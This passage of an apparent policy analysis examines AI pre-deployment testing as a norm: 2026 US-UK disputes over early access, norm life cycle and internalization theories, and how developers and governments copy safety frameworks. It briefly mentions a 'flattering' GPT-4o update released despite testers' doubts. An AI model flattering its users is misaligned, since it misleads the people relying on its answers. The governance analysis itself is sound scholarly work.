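The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was the first named official to comment on the record about renewed access. He said the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is Google's model, and the reported request had been to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing. He also did not make clear whether the institute had received Argon before Google's first customers did.

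The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. But Narayan came close to admitting a wider problem. He was confident that the institute could test the latest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", and he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

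Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic included the UK institute among the outside testers of Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute had therefore regained access to models from at least one of the two companies within a single model version.

Britain has done little to prevent this from happening again. On 13 October Byrne's committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the institute, then questioned the institute and senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). At the end of November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked developers to cooperate with it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.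 If other governments come to rely on British tests, another American request to hold models back would leave them without results as well.

### The change of administration in 2025

Testing had already continued through one major change in US policy. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. The US institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on that order, but either the companies or the new administration, which had little sympathy for the idea of AI safety, could have let them lapse.

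In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US institute, dropping the word "safety". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long under the guise of national security. The department told the institute to focus on dangers that tests could demonstrate, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses. It also told the institute to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which suggests that officials were already somewhat suspicious of foreign oversight of American models.

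The testing itself continued, and by May 2026 the institute had agreements with five developers, up from two. The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about most other AI policy, so its continuation is good evidence that American officials of both parties find early access useful. But they value it for different reasons. An official who mainly wants to know what a new model could do to American networks doesn't particularly need the British or the public to know it too.

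### The US institute in November 2026

By November 2026 the US institute was on its third name and had no permanent director. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The institute's $10 million budget was still about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although most of the leading developers are in the United States and Britain has none of comparable size. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support.

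Officials had also recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more funding.

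White House officials who learned of an alarming result could act on it much faster than a small division of the Commerce Department. But the same officials want American companies to dominate AI, and a tester who reports to them may hesitate to embarrass one of those companies. Published results would give outsiders some way to notice such hesitation, but the institute has stopped publishing them.

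In August members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing. The reported reason was that officials were putting the June executive order into effect. That could reasonably explain a pause of a few weeks, but the framework was ready by August and the institute had still not resumed publication in November.

The halt makes the British tests more important to everyone outside government. Both governments examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, but the public has seen only the British findings. If the September request had lasted, Americans would have had to rely on the developers and their private testers to learn what the next model could do.

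## Does the norm life cycle model fit this spread?

The life cycle model, the standard theory of how norms spread, is better at explaining how promises to test AI models spread to dozens of companies than why some of the first companies to make those promises later weakened them.

### The three stages

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. A norm emerges through norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about how others ought to behave, who try to win governments over. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who helped found what became the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. The organization had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Entrepreneurs also need an organizational platform, which can be a body built for the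 cause, like Dunant's, or an existing one such as the World Bank.

Once enough governments agree, the norm passes a tipping point and cascades. Early adopters, international organizations and activists press the remaining governments with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. If the cascade goes far enough, people stop debating the norm, as has largely happened with women's right to vote.

| Stage | Main actors | Why they act | How the norm spreads |
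|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and their platforms | Altruism, empathy, belief in the cause | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organizations, activist networks | Wish for legitimacy, conformity and esteem | Socialization through praise, censure and incentives |
| Internalization | Professions and the officials they train | The norm goes without saying | Training, habit, repetition |

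Finnemore and Sikkink observe that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. The campaign for women's suffrage began in 1848, and by 1930 it had succeeded in 20 states, about a third of those that then existed. Some 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but afterwards countries did so without that pressure. Similarly, 60 states supported a ban on land mines by May 1997, and 124 joined the treaty that December.

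The one-third threshold is an observation from a few cases. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. They add that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, such as the countries that make land mines in the case of a land mine ban.

### Who promoted testing, and from where

METR's staff best fit the role of norm entrepreneur. They examined GPT-4 before any company had promised a government to test its models, and later published comparisons of safety frameworks that other companies could work from. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is similar advocacy. It takes newcomers through a detailed example commitment, in the hope that wider interest will lead more institutions to develop their own.

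Anthropic also tried to win over its rivals by publishing a policy first and hoping for a "race to the top". It is an odd norm entrepreneur because it sells the product that the norm restrains, but Finnemore and Sikkink do not require entrepreneurs to be selfless. They write that many act on a new understanding of their own interests and calculate carefully how to change what others want.

The platforms included METR, the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and the government institutes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) discusses how the institutes might help set common rules. A platform's other purposes can change the norm it promotes. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Something similar happened to the US institute in 2025, when the Commerce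 Department narrowed its work to dangers that tests could demonstrate.

The shift from "safety" to "security" in the institutes' names fits the theory fairly well. Norm entrepreneurs often make progress by renaming an issue. Campaigners against female genital mutilation, for instance, got little response while people called the practice circumcision. Calling AI testing a security matter probably helped it survive under an administration that disliked talk of AI safety, although it also narrowed what the testers were supposed to look for.

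### Where the tipping point falls

The model puts the tipping point at a third of possible adopters, so finding it requires knowing how many there are. For suffrage, that was the number of states, but there is no agreed list of companies that ought to test. The table therefore uses four possible lists. In it, a pledge means signing the White House, Seoul or Chinese industry commitments, and access means a signed agreement with the US institute.

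| Group of companies | Pledge | Safety framework | Government access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 leading US developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI) | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 4 (80%) |
| 9 leading developers worldwide (the same, plus Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) | 9 (100%) | 5 (56%) | 4 (44%) |
| 25 signatories of the White House or Seoul commitments | 25 (100%) | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
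| 39 to 42 signatories, including the Chinese commitments | All | 12 (29–31%) | 5 (12–13%) |

The 25 companies are the 16 White House signatories and the 18 Seoul signatories that Stelling and colleagues account for, with the nine that signed both counted once. Another 17 companies signed the Chinese commitments, up to three of which had also signed at Seoul, so adding them brings the largest group to between 39 and 42 members.

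Everyone in the last two groups has made a pledge by definition, so those rows cannot show how widely pledging spread. It is also debatable whether the Chinese commitments belong in the count. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found them strikingly similar to the international ones and saw "a surprising consensus" between the two countries' developers, but the Chinese commitments require no thresholds at which a company would stop. Without them, seven of the nine leading developers (78%) have pledged.

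The share of the five American developers with a published framework passed a third in December 2023, when OpenAI became the second to publish one. Among the nine developers worldwide, the share reached a third in May 2024 with Google DeepMind's framework. Among the 25 signatories, it passed a third in 2025 with the ninth framework. The largest group is still one or two frameworks short of a third.

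A cascade of adoption should also follow a tipping point. Only two of the nine leading developers, Meta and xAI, published a framework after Google DeepMind did, and they took most of a year or longer. There was a rush among the 25 signatories in 2025, but several companies were meeting a deadline they had accepted at the Seoul summit. That summit is therefore the most plausible turning point, and only 3 of the 25 (12%) had a framework at the time. Government access has no obvious tipping point. The US institute signed two agreements in August 2024 and three more in May 2026.

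The access figures also depend on what counts as government access. The Seoul signatories agreed to give "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" details they could not publish (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). If that promise counted, all 18 signatories would qualify, or 72% of the 25. But sending a government information is much less than letting it run its own tests, and a clause about home governments does little to help British testers get access to American models.

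Any such count treats careful and vague frameworks as equal. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post welcoming the Seoul text, complained that people noticed which companies had a safety plan but rarely looked at what the plans said or whether companies followed them.

If states are the unit, as in the original theory, the testing norm is still at an early stage. The 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are about 15% of the UN's 193 members, and endorsing a declaration is easier than testing a model. But for this norm, which states adopt it matters more than how many do. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and if either country abandoned the norm, it would not cover many of the models it was meant for.

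### Companies as adopters

The theory was built for governments. Companies appear mainly in a footnote about activists who lobby polluters directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell sandwich boxes. Finnemore has since listed technology firms among those who define and promote norms for cyberspace, so extending the theory to AI companies seems reasonable.

The order of events fits the model rather well if companies take the place of countries. The earliest suffrage laws came from domestic campaigns and the later ones from international influence. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where some staff worried about catastrophic risk, wrote their frameworks before they were asked to at any summit. Amazon and Microsoft, which had shown less sign of this concern, followed after Seoul.

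The comparison between states and AI companies fails because they seek approval from different audiences. A government that joins late wants the respect of other governments, partly because its own citizens judge it by what foreigners think. DeepSeek and Alibaba have less reason to care what Anthropic or the British government thinks of them, and they signed commitments organized at home. A company can also change greatly between one promise and the next. Inflection signed the White House commitments in 2023, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and signed the Seoul commitments two months later.

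American reluctance need not stop a norm from spreading. Petrova argues that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions spread quickly partly because the United States, Russia and China opposed them, which gave campaigners and smaller governments something to organize around. Britain's offer in November 2026 to share its institute's expertise with other countries has only a limited resemblance to those campaigns, because countries could give up their own mines without American help, while the UK institute cannot test an unreleased American model unless someone gives it access.

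### The retreat

Some accounts assume that AI safety rules only get firmer. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes a path from a single company's policy to joint pledges to law, and cites aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards became the basis for federal rules. Part of this has happened in AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state legislation from California to Massachusetts is converging on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has fought such laws and international summits have moved on to investment and adoption.

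Yet Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause within two months of California's law taking effect. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also loosened similar pledges. Finnemore and Sikkink say that norms do not inevitably complete the life cycle and that many never reach the tipping point. But none of their three stages covers a norm that companies or states adopt widely and then weaken.

One answer is that testing and pausing are separate norms. Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating a whole institution, such as slavery or sovereignty, as one norm. The expectation that a company tests its most capable models has held up, and companies that publish late still offer excuses. The expectation that a company will pause voluntarily after a bad test result was always weaker and has declined.

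The norms themselves may partly explain the difference. Research that Finnemore and Sikkink review suggests that specific norms do better than vague ones, and that norms against bodily harm to innocent people do especially well when the link between act and injury is short. "Test before release" is fairly specific, despite the arguments over what counts as release. "Pause if the risk is too high" requires a company to judge a harm that has not happened and would reach its victims only through several other people's actions.

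### Norms that stay in dispute

Scholars of norm contestation have a more basic objection, that people keep arguing about norms even after accepting them. In *Agency of the Governed* (2017), the political scientist Antje Wiener, the best known of these scholars, distinguishes reactive contestation, in which people object to a norm or to a breach of it, from proactive contestation, in which they help work out what it should mean. She thinks it vital to ask who gets the chance to do either, because such arguments themselves shape norms.

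Access to the debate over AI testing is very uneven. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on a draft of the American testing framework in 2026, while developers outside the August meeting could not read the final version. On Wiener's approach, this unequal access is a bigger weakness than the disputes over what counts as a release, because those disputes help to define the norm.

In *Norm internalisation revisited* (*Global Constitutionalism*, 2019), García Iommi uses Wiener's theory to repair the life cycle model. She objects to the idea that actors follow an internalized norm almost automatically. In her account, a norm is internalized when it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation. Roughly, this means that official rules contain it, the relevant group treats it as binding, and individuals accept it in light of their own background. People can still break an internalized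 norm and argue over how it applies. Her test case is the ban on torture.

By this standard, testing is only partly internalized. It has formal validity in Europe, less in California, where the law leaves the tests to the companies, and almost none in American federal law. The leading Western developers recognize the norm, judging by the excuses they make when they depart from it. When OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, it was disputing how the norm applied, without rejecting it. But when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, it rejected the rule itself, at least for a company acting alone.

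García Iommi also adds a fourth stage to the original model, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced by another. All three may be happening here. A single check just before launch is becoming obsolete, the move to security has changed what governments test for, and at Anthropic a duty to publish and justify the risks has largely replaced the duty to pause.

The model's defenders can accept most of this. García Iommi herself calls the model a powerful heuristic and keeps its first two stages. Finnemore wrote in 2017 that shared beliefs are rarely settled for good, that each new case refines what a norm means, and that failure may even be the usual outcome. Defenders can also argue that three years is a short time. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach its tipping point, and the much faster campaign against violence against women took nearly 20 to reach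 a cascade.

These replies protect the theory but make it harder to test. If a cascade confirms the model and a retreat shows only that the cycle was incomplete, almost any history of AI testing would fit. Under a stricter version, the norm tipped at Seoul, and companies such as Mistral and Z.ai would be expected to publish frameworks soon afterward without a new deadline. More than two years after they signed, neither was known to have done so.

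Finnemore and Sikkink expect repeated behavior to turn a norm into a habit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which each release that passes without visible trouble makes the next lapse easier to accept. It cites accounts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who, according to the paper, left frontier laboratories between 2024 and 2026. People unhappy enough to leave may overstate how much the norm has weakened. As a broader check, the paper proposes coding every revision of the companies' frameworks and model cards as stricter or looser and comparing the changes with competitors' launches and safety incidents.

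## Have labs and institutes internalized the norm?

Developers and government institutes have internalized testing if they run tests because their staff think they should, or because it no longer occurs to anyone to skip them. This description is fairly convincing for the people who do the testing, but less so for the executives who decide whether a worrying result should delay a launch.

Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the last stage of a norm's development to professional training, habit and repetition. The international lawyers Harold Koh and Ian Johnstone describe in more detail how a rule can become established in an organization, and how a profession can limit what its members can plausibly claim the rule means.

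### How a rule becomes a routine

Governments often follow human rights rules that no police force can make them follow, and Koh (1999) tries to explain why in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* He distinguishes four ways conduct can match a rule, using the example of English drivers keeping left. One driver might do so by coincidence, though millions could not. Drivers who conform keep left when it is convenient and feel no duty to when it isn't. Drivers who comply have outside reasons, such as avoiding a fine or a crash. Drivers who obey have made the rule part of their own values. A motorist who brakes on seeing a police car is complying with the speed limit, while one who keeps to it with no witnesses has probably internalized it.

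In Koh's account, an organization comes to obey a rule in three steps, which he calls interaction, interpretation and internalization. Campaigners or officials first draw the organization into a court, treaty body or similar forum, which interprets the rule for the case at hand. The organization then writes that interpretation into its own procedures and assigns staff to follow it, much as corporations did with rules on workplace safety and sexual harassment. Eventually, breaking the rule interferes with everything else the organization does, so it mostly follows the rule without deciding each time whether to.

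One of Koh's examples concerns the US Coast Guard. In 1988 a presidential proclamation extended American territorial waters from three miles to twelve. Four years later, the United States began returning Haitian refugees it stopped on the high seas, while bringing those who reached its waters ashore for legal proceedings. In November 1992 the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and planned to send the passengers back. A Justice Department official then learned of an earlier legal opinion on the twelve-mile limit, and after consulting the State and Justice departments, the Coast Guard brought the boat to shore. Officials had adopted the twelve-mile limit for other purposes, but it now constrained them when they would have preferred to ignore it.

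OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity is a similar case. OpenAI's framework already defined Critical, and its staff had to compare Astra with that definition, although they could have used an outside tester's results as an excuse for a lower rating. But unlike the Coast Guard, which could not rewrite the president's proclamation, a developer can revise its own framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

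Koh's theory also allows for mixed motives. Americans began wearing seat belts, he says, because of tickets, insurance benefits, public slogans, a wish to be law-abiding, and cars that made a noise until the driver buckled up. His children, who grew up with belts, think of wearing one as part of being law-abiding. So even if developers first promised tests to please the White House, their staff may since have come to believe in testing. Anyone who joined Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind after May 2024 has never worked there without a published safety framework.

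### Who decides what the rule means

Johnstone (1991), in *Treaty Interpretation*, applied the literary theorist Stanley Fish's idea of an interpretive community to treaties. Fish argued that readers agree about a text because they share training and habits, not because the words have only one possible meaning. A treaty's words can often be read in several ways, and usually no court will choose between them. But a government cannot give them any meaning it likes, because the people who work with treaties share conventions about which arguments are reasonable.

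He identifies a narrow community, roughly the officials who negotiate and carry out a particular treaty, and a broad one, the wider profession. Government legal advisers have a key role because they work for one side but have to make arguments that the other members will take seriously.

Johnstone's main example is a dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to restrict missile defenses. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to build defenses in space, announced that the treaty allowed more development and testing than officials had previously said. Senators, former negotiators and allied governments objected. The administration kept following the traditional reading but insisted that the broader one was legally correct. Johnstone chose the case because the two governments were unlikely to submit such a political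 treaty to an impartial tribunal. Most promises to test AI models are also unlikely to come before one.

For AI testing, the narrow community would be the people who work on a particular model or access agreement: the developer's safety staff, scientists at the government institutes, and private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The broad community would also include standards writers and researchers who study the frameworks. For example, the comparison of frameworks and international standards by Ziosi and colleagues has 23 authors, who list 16 affiliations, including Oxford research groups, the Standards Council of Canada and several non-profits, but no frontier developer.

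Some members of such communities have more influence than others. As Michael Waibel points out in Opinio Juris' *The Rise of Interpretive Communities in Treaty Interpretation* (2015), becoming an international judge usually takes decades, much longer than becoming a human rights activist, but only the judge can issue binding decisions. Government legal advisers cannot issue them either, but they are extremely influential because states mostly interpret their own obligations. AI developers do the same, so their safety staff probably have more influence than any outside evaluator over what "adequate testing" means in practice.

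### Signs of a shared profession

The frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology, according to Ziosi and colleagues. At OpenAI, for example, "Critical" is the highest rating, while Google DeepMind calls each of its thresholds a "critical capability level". A specialist can easily translate between the two, but a minister might think both companies had reported the same thing.

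Testers' methods have more in common. In 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and METR later replaced its own system with it. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment evaluations on the other's public models and published the results. This was not pre-deployment testing, but both companies voluntarily let a direct competitor examine their work.

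People also move between the organizations. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US institute. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist at the UK institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

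These moves are good evidence that testers share professional standards, since an institute would be unlikely to hire its technical leaders from companies whose methods it thought worthless. They are weaker evidence that whole companies share those standards. The people who care most about testing may leave companies that don't value it and gather at employers that do, which would strengthen the profession but weaken the norm at the companies they left.

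Companies have also made particular people responsible for testing, as Koh would expect. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and Google has an AGI Safety Council. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have channels for reporting problems such as breaches of the rules. But Ziosi and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they compared are ambiguous about, or don't address, whether the people responsible will have enough resources to do the work. Without those resources, they can do little to change a launch date.

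### Testing without an audience

If this view is right, developers should test even when nobody is watching and even when testing is against their immediate interests. They should give reasons for any departure from the norm that other professionals accept, and those professionals should criticize breaches.

Outsiders learn about private testing only through disclosures, leaks and accidents, so the incidents that came to light in July 2026 are useful evidence. They showed that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had all been running demanding cyber tests out of public view, which suggests that testing had become routine. But the developers also had a commercial reason to measure what their models could do, so some of this testing may be what Koh calls coincidence.

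The incidents also show a danger of routine, since the UK institute admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the common practice of giving agents internet access. Koh regards habit as a strength because people stop calculating whether to follow a rule, but they may also stop asking whether their usual way of following it is still safe.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers follow the norm when it is inconvenient. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up a planned launch, but testers get less time than they used to, and developers have left slow trials with human participants out of some recent reports. Most leading developers follow the norm when the test is automated and quick. For slow tests, they seem to follow it only when convenient, like the drivers in Koh's example who keep left only when it suits them.

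### OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) offers a way to examine that reason. Stimmer divides an argument about a norm into a frame, the rule someone invokes, and a claim, the action they say follows from it. If one state argues that the ban on torture means another must stop waterboarding, the ban is the frame and stopping is the claim. The argument also rests on grounds, the facts of the case.

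OpenAI disputed only whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, not whether developers should publish system cards for such models. Stimmer thinks a dispute mainly about the facts may weaken a norm less than other disputes, because both sides may still agree on the rule and what it requires.

The explanation also became more specific. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025, its safety head, Johannes Heidecke, said that the model was no more intelligent than the company's o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with it. Another tester could check those reasons and disagree with them. Stimmer contrasts such precise arguments with President George W. Bush's repeated statement that the United States does not torture, which did not specify which treatment of detainees he meant. A developer that says only that it tests its models thoroughly is being similarly vague.

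None of this proves that OpenAI believed its own argument. Stimmer accepts that governments may use frames strategically. The political scientist Tine Hanrieder goes further in *The false promise of the better argument*, arguing that genuine persuasion can be neither observed nor known, so a scholar who claims to have found it is relying on a personal view of which argument was better. *Ian Johnstone and Steven Ratner (eds), Talking International Law*, a review of a 2021 book that Johnstone co-edited, lists true persuasion among many effects of legal argument, along with strategic advantage, claims to authority and the silencing of other voices.

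Johnstone makes a more modest claim, that an interpretive community limits how its members can justify themselves, whether or not they are sincere. *The power of interpretive communities* (Johnstone 2004) describes three kinds of power that legal argument has in the UN Security Council: it shapes the terms on which members deal with each other, steers them indirectly, and can sometimes change a government's position. The first is easy to find in AI, where developers now defend releases by talking about thresholds, evaluations and safeguards. The third is harder to demonstrate. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 after researchers at rival companies had criticized the company, but it may have been planning to do so anyway.

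An excuse can bind the company that makes it even if it is insincere. Stimmer writes that widespread acceptance of an interpretation can "entrap" even powerful states that would later prefer to depart from it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model, so it could hardly give the same reason for a model that was. OpenAI released both GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra with system cards.

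### Criticism from inside the industry

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI over Grok 4, as the internalization view predicts. But xAI is a competitor, so criticizing it took little courage. It would be stronger evidence of internalization if they criticized their own employers as readily, or if researchers at xAI had complained.

The July 2026 employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence in one respect, because signing it openly may annoy the people who decide on promotions, whereas criticizing a rival may please them. But the letter is about the pace of development, not testing. Someone can want slower development without thinking that any particular test is obligatory, or support strict testing without seeing a need to slow down. The letter may also be a sign that staff have little influence, since people who can persuade their managers in private have less reason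 to write in public, though employees sometimes publish letters to influence governments or other companies when their own managers already agree with them.

### Do executives believe it too?

Safety staff may accept the norm while the executives above them don't. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put new products ahead of safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied publicly that Leike was right that the company had much more to do. Altman did not argue that safety was the wrong priority, which is some evidence that he felt he could not argue that in public.

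Defenders of the internalization view can reply that it does not depend on what executives privately think. The Coast Guard brought the refugees ashore because its procedures required it, though its officers may well have been annoyed. If a release cannot go ahead until certain evaluations are complete, the model will be tested even if the chief executive is indifferent.

That reply is good on whether tests happen, but it does less to show that the results matter. OpenAI's management can overrule its safety advisers, and the company released the flattering update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts. The beliefs of a few people at the top matter a great deal in such decisions. Koh's account is less helpful in explaining them, because most AI procedures require staff to run a test but leave the response to a bad result to judgment.

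### A small and dependent profession

The community of outside testers is small, and the same few names appear in several developers' system cards. Most of these testers need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and some accept payment from it. An evaluator who is too critical may not get access to the next model, and outsiders might not know why.

Small size alone is not a serious problem, since few people understand any given arms treaty, and members of a small group who know each other can quickly notice when one of them makes a bad argument. Dependence on the parties being judged isn't disqualifying either, because the legal advisers who are important in Johnstone's account work for the governments whose conduct they interpret.

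But the objections that held the Reagan administration to the old reading of the missile treaty came from senators, allies and former negotiators, whom it could not dismiss, rather than from its own advisers. Fewer people are in that position in AI testing. Legislators can object, but they usually know only what a developer has chosen to publish. The US institute has stopped publishing its reviews, the UK institute can lose its access, and the EU's AI Office, which can demand access by law, receives developers' reports in confidence.

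### Is there a shared reading at all?

Johnstone argues that a community limits how its members can interpret a rule. If so, the wide disagreement over what counts as adequate testing may mean that no such community exists.

Stimmer's work suggests a more precise answer, because people can agree on a rule but disagree about what it requires, or agree on what it requires but disagree about the rule itself. She describes four ways a dispute can end, and AI testing has a rough example of each.

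| Outcome | What the parties agree on | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The rule and what it requires | Leading American developers test their flagship models for cyber and biological dangers |
| Recognition | The rule, but not what it requires | Developers and critics accept testing before release but disagree on whether it must come before staff use the model |
| Neglect | The action, but not the rule behind it | American and British officials both want early access, for partly different reasons |
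| Impasse | Neither | Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether one company should pause alone |

Most disputes over adequacy belong in the second row, because both sides accept the rule and disagree about how to apply it. These disputes don't show that the rule is missing, but they do leave it imprecise, and Stimmer regards a norm as stronger when people have clearer expectations about how to apply it. She developed her categories for well-established international law, such as the ban on the use of force. Pre-deployment testing is three years old and mostly voluntary, so people probably feel less bound by it.

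According to Stimmer, an outcome is stable when the parties agree on the rule, not just on the action. The third row is therefore the most fragile kind of agreement. The American and British governments had different reasons for wanting early access, which hardly mattered while both were testing the same models. The difference began to matter in September 2026, when the White House reportedly wanted to go first.

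## Are developers and governments copying one another?

Developers and governments have clearly borrowed from one another since 2023. They mostly borrowed names, phrases and the general outline of their commitments, then filled in the details to suit themselves. Whether this counts as copying depends on why they did it. Sociologists have long studied why organizations become alike.

### Why organizations grow alike

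In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become similar. They argued that the first to adopt a new practice usually want to improve their work. Once enough organizations have adopted it, latecomers do so because it makes them look legitimate, whether or not it improves their work.

Sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell traced the similarity among organizations to coercion, imitation and shared professional training. Coercion comes from organizations that others depend on. It can be formal, such as a regulator's requirement that a factory install pollution controls, or informal, such as a funder's expectations.

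Imitation is a response to uncertainty. Managers who don't fully understand a technology, or aren't sure what they are trying to achieve, can save effort by copying an organization that looks successful. One of DiMaggio and Powell's examples is the Japanese government, which sent officials in the late nineteenth century to study the police in France and the navy in Britain.

Professional training can make organizations alike because specialists who studied the same subjects and move between the same employers tend to think of the same solution first. DiMaggio and Powell admitted that coercion, imitation and professional norms are often hard to tell apart in practice.

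John Meyer and Brian Rowan had described the likely side effect of copying in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). An organization may need a formal policy to win support, but following it strictly can interfere with the work. So it keeps the policy and lets its staff work as before, which they call decoupling. It then has reason to avoid inspections or make them ceremonial, because a thorough inspector would notice the gap between policy and practice.

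A developer can also close the gap between its policy and its conduct by rewriting the policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic may well have followed the policy in force, so this is not strictly decoupling, but anyone relying on the original promise would have been just as disappointed.

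### Imitation or learning?

An organization learns from another if it looks at how a practice has worked and judges that it would suit its own needs too. It imitates if it adopts the practice without making that judgment. OpenAI claimed to have learned when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, crediting its own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field". Any company could make that claim, so the changes a company makes to a practice are better evidence of learning. A company that has thought about a practice will usually drop the parts that don't suit it.

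If developers were copying one another, adoption should cluster after a prominent developer goes first. Safety frameworks did spread this way, but much of the rush in 2025 was due to the Seoul deadline, which is closer to informal coercion than to imitation.

If developers and governments are copying one another, their documents should also share wording. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that it drew on Anthropic's and Meta's work, and New York's legislators took language from California's law, though they had good reason to spare companies from two sets of rules. Stelling et al. and Ziosi et al. both compared the frameworks in detail, but neither study measured how much text the frameworks share or traced who borrowed from whom.

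Finally, imitation should lead some organizations to adopt practices that don't fit them. Some companies that signed the White House commitments pledged to protect model weights although they largely did not build models. But every company signed the same text, so this shows only that they accepted terms that suited other companies.

### Did other countries copy Britain's institute?

The government institutes are a better example of imitation. Britain announced its institute in late October 2023, and the United States announced one within a week, before the British institute had published any test results. Japan followed in February 2024, when the British institute still had very little record to judge. Both governments may have thought the idea was sound, but they could not have learned that from the British institute's record.

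Singapore, Canada, South Korea and India then copied the name "AI Safety Institute" but gave their institutes rather different work. Most of these countries have no frontier developer, so an institute modeled closely on Britain's would have had few unreleased models to test. Canada's institute turned mostly to research, and Singapore's to work such as testing safeguards in several languages.

Governments also had a diplomatic reason to set up an institute. Those at the Seoul summit had agreed to link their institutes, and Canada and South Korea opened theirs in the same month that the international network launched. A government could want an institute so that it could join the network's meetings, whether or not its officials believed that British testing worked.

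### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices with access to its internal systems. Enough detail about the dates and terms is public to compare the explanations closely.

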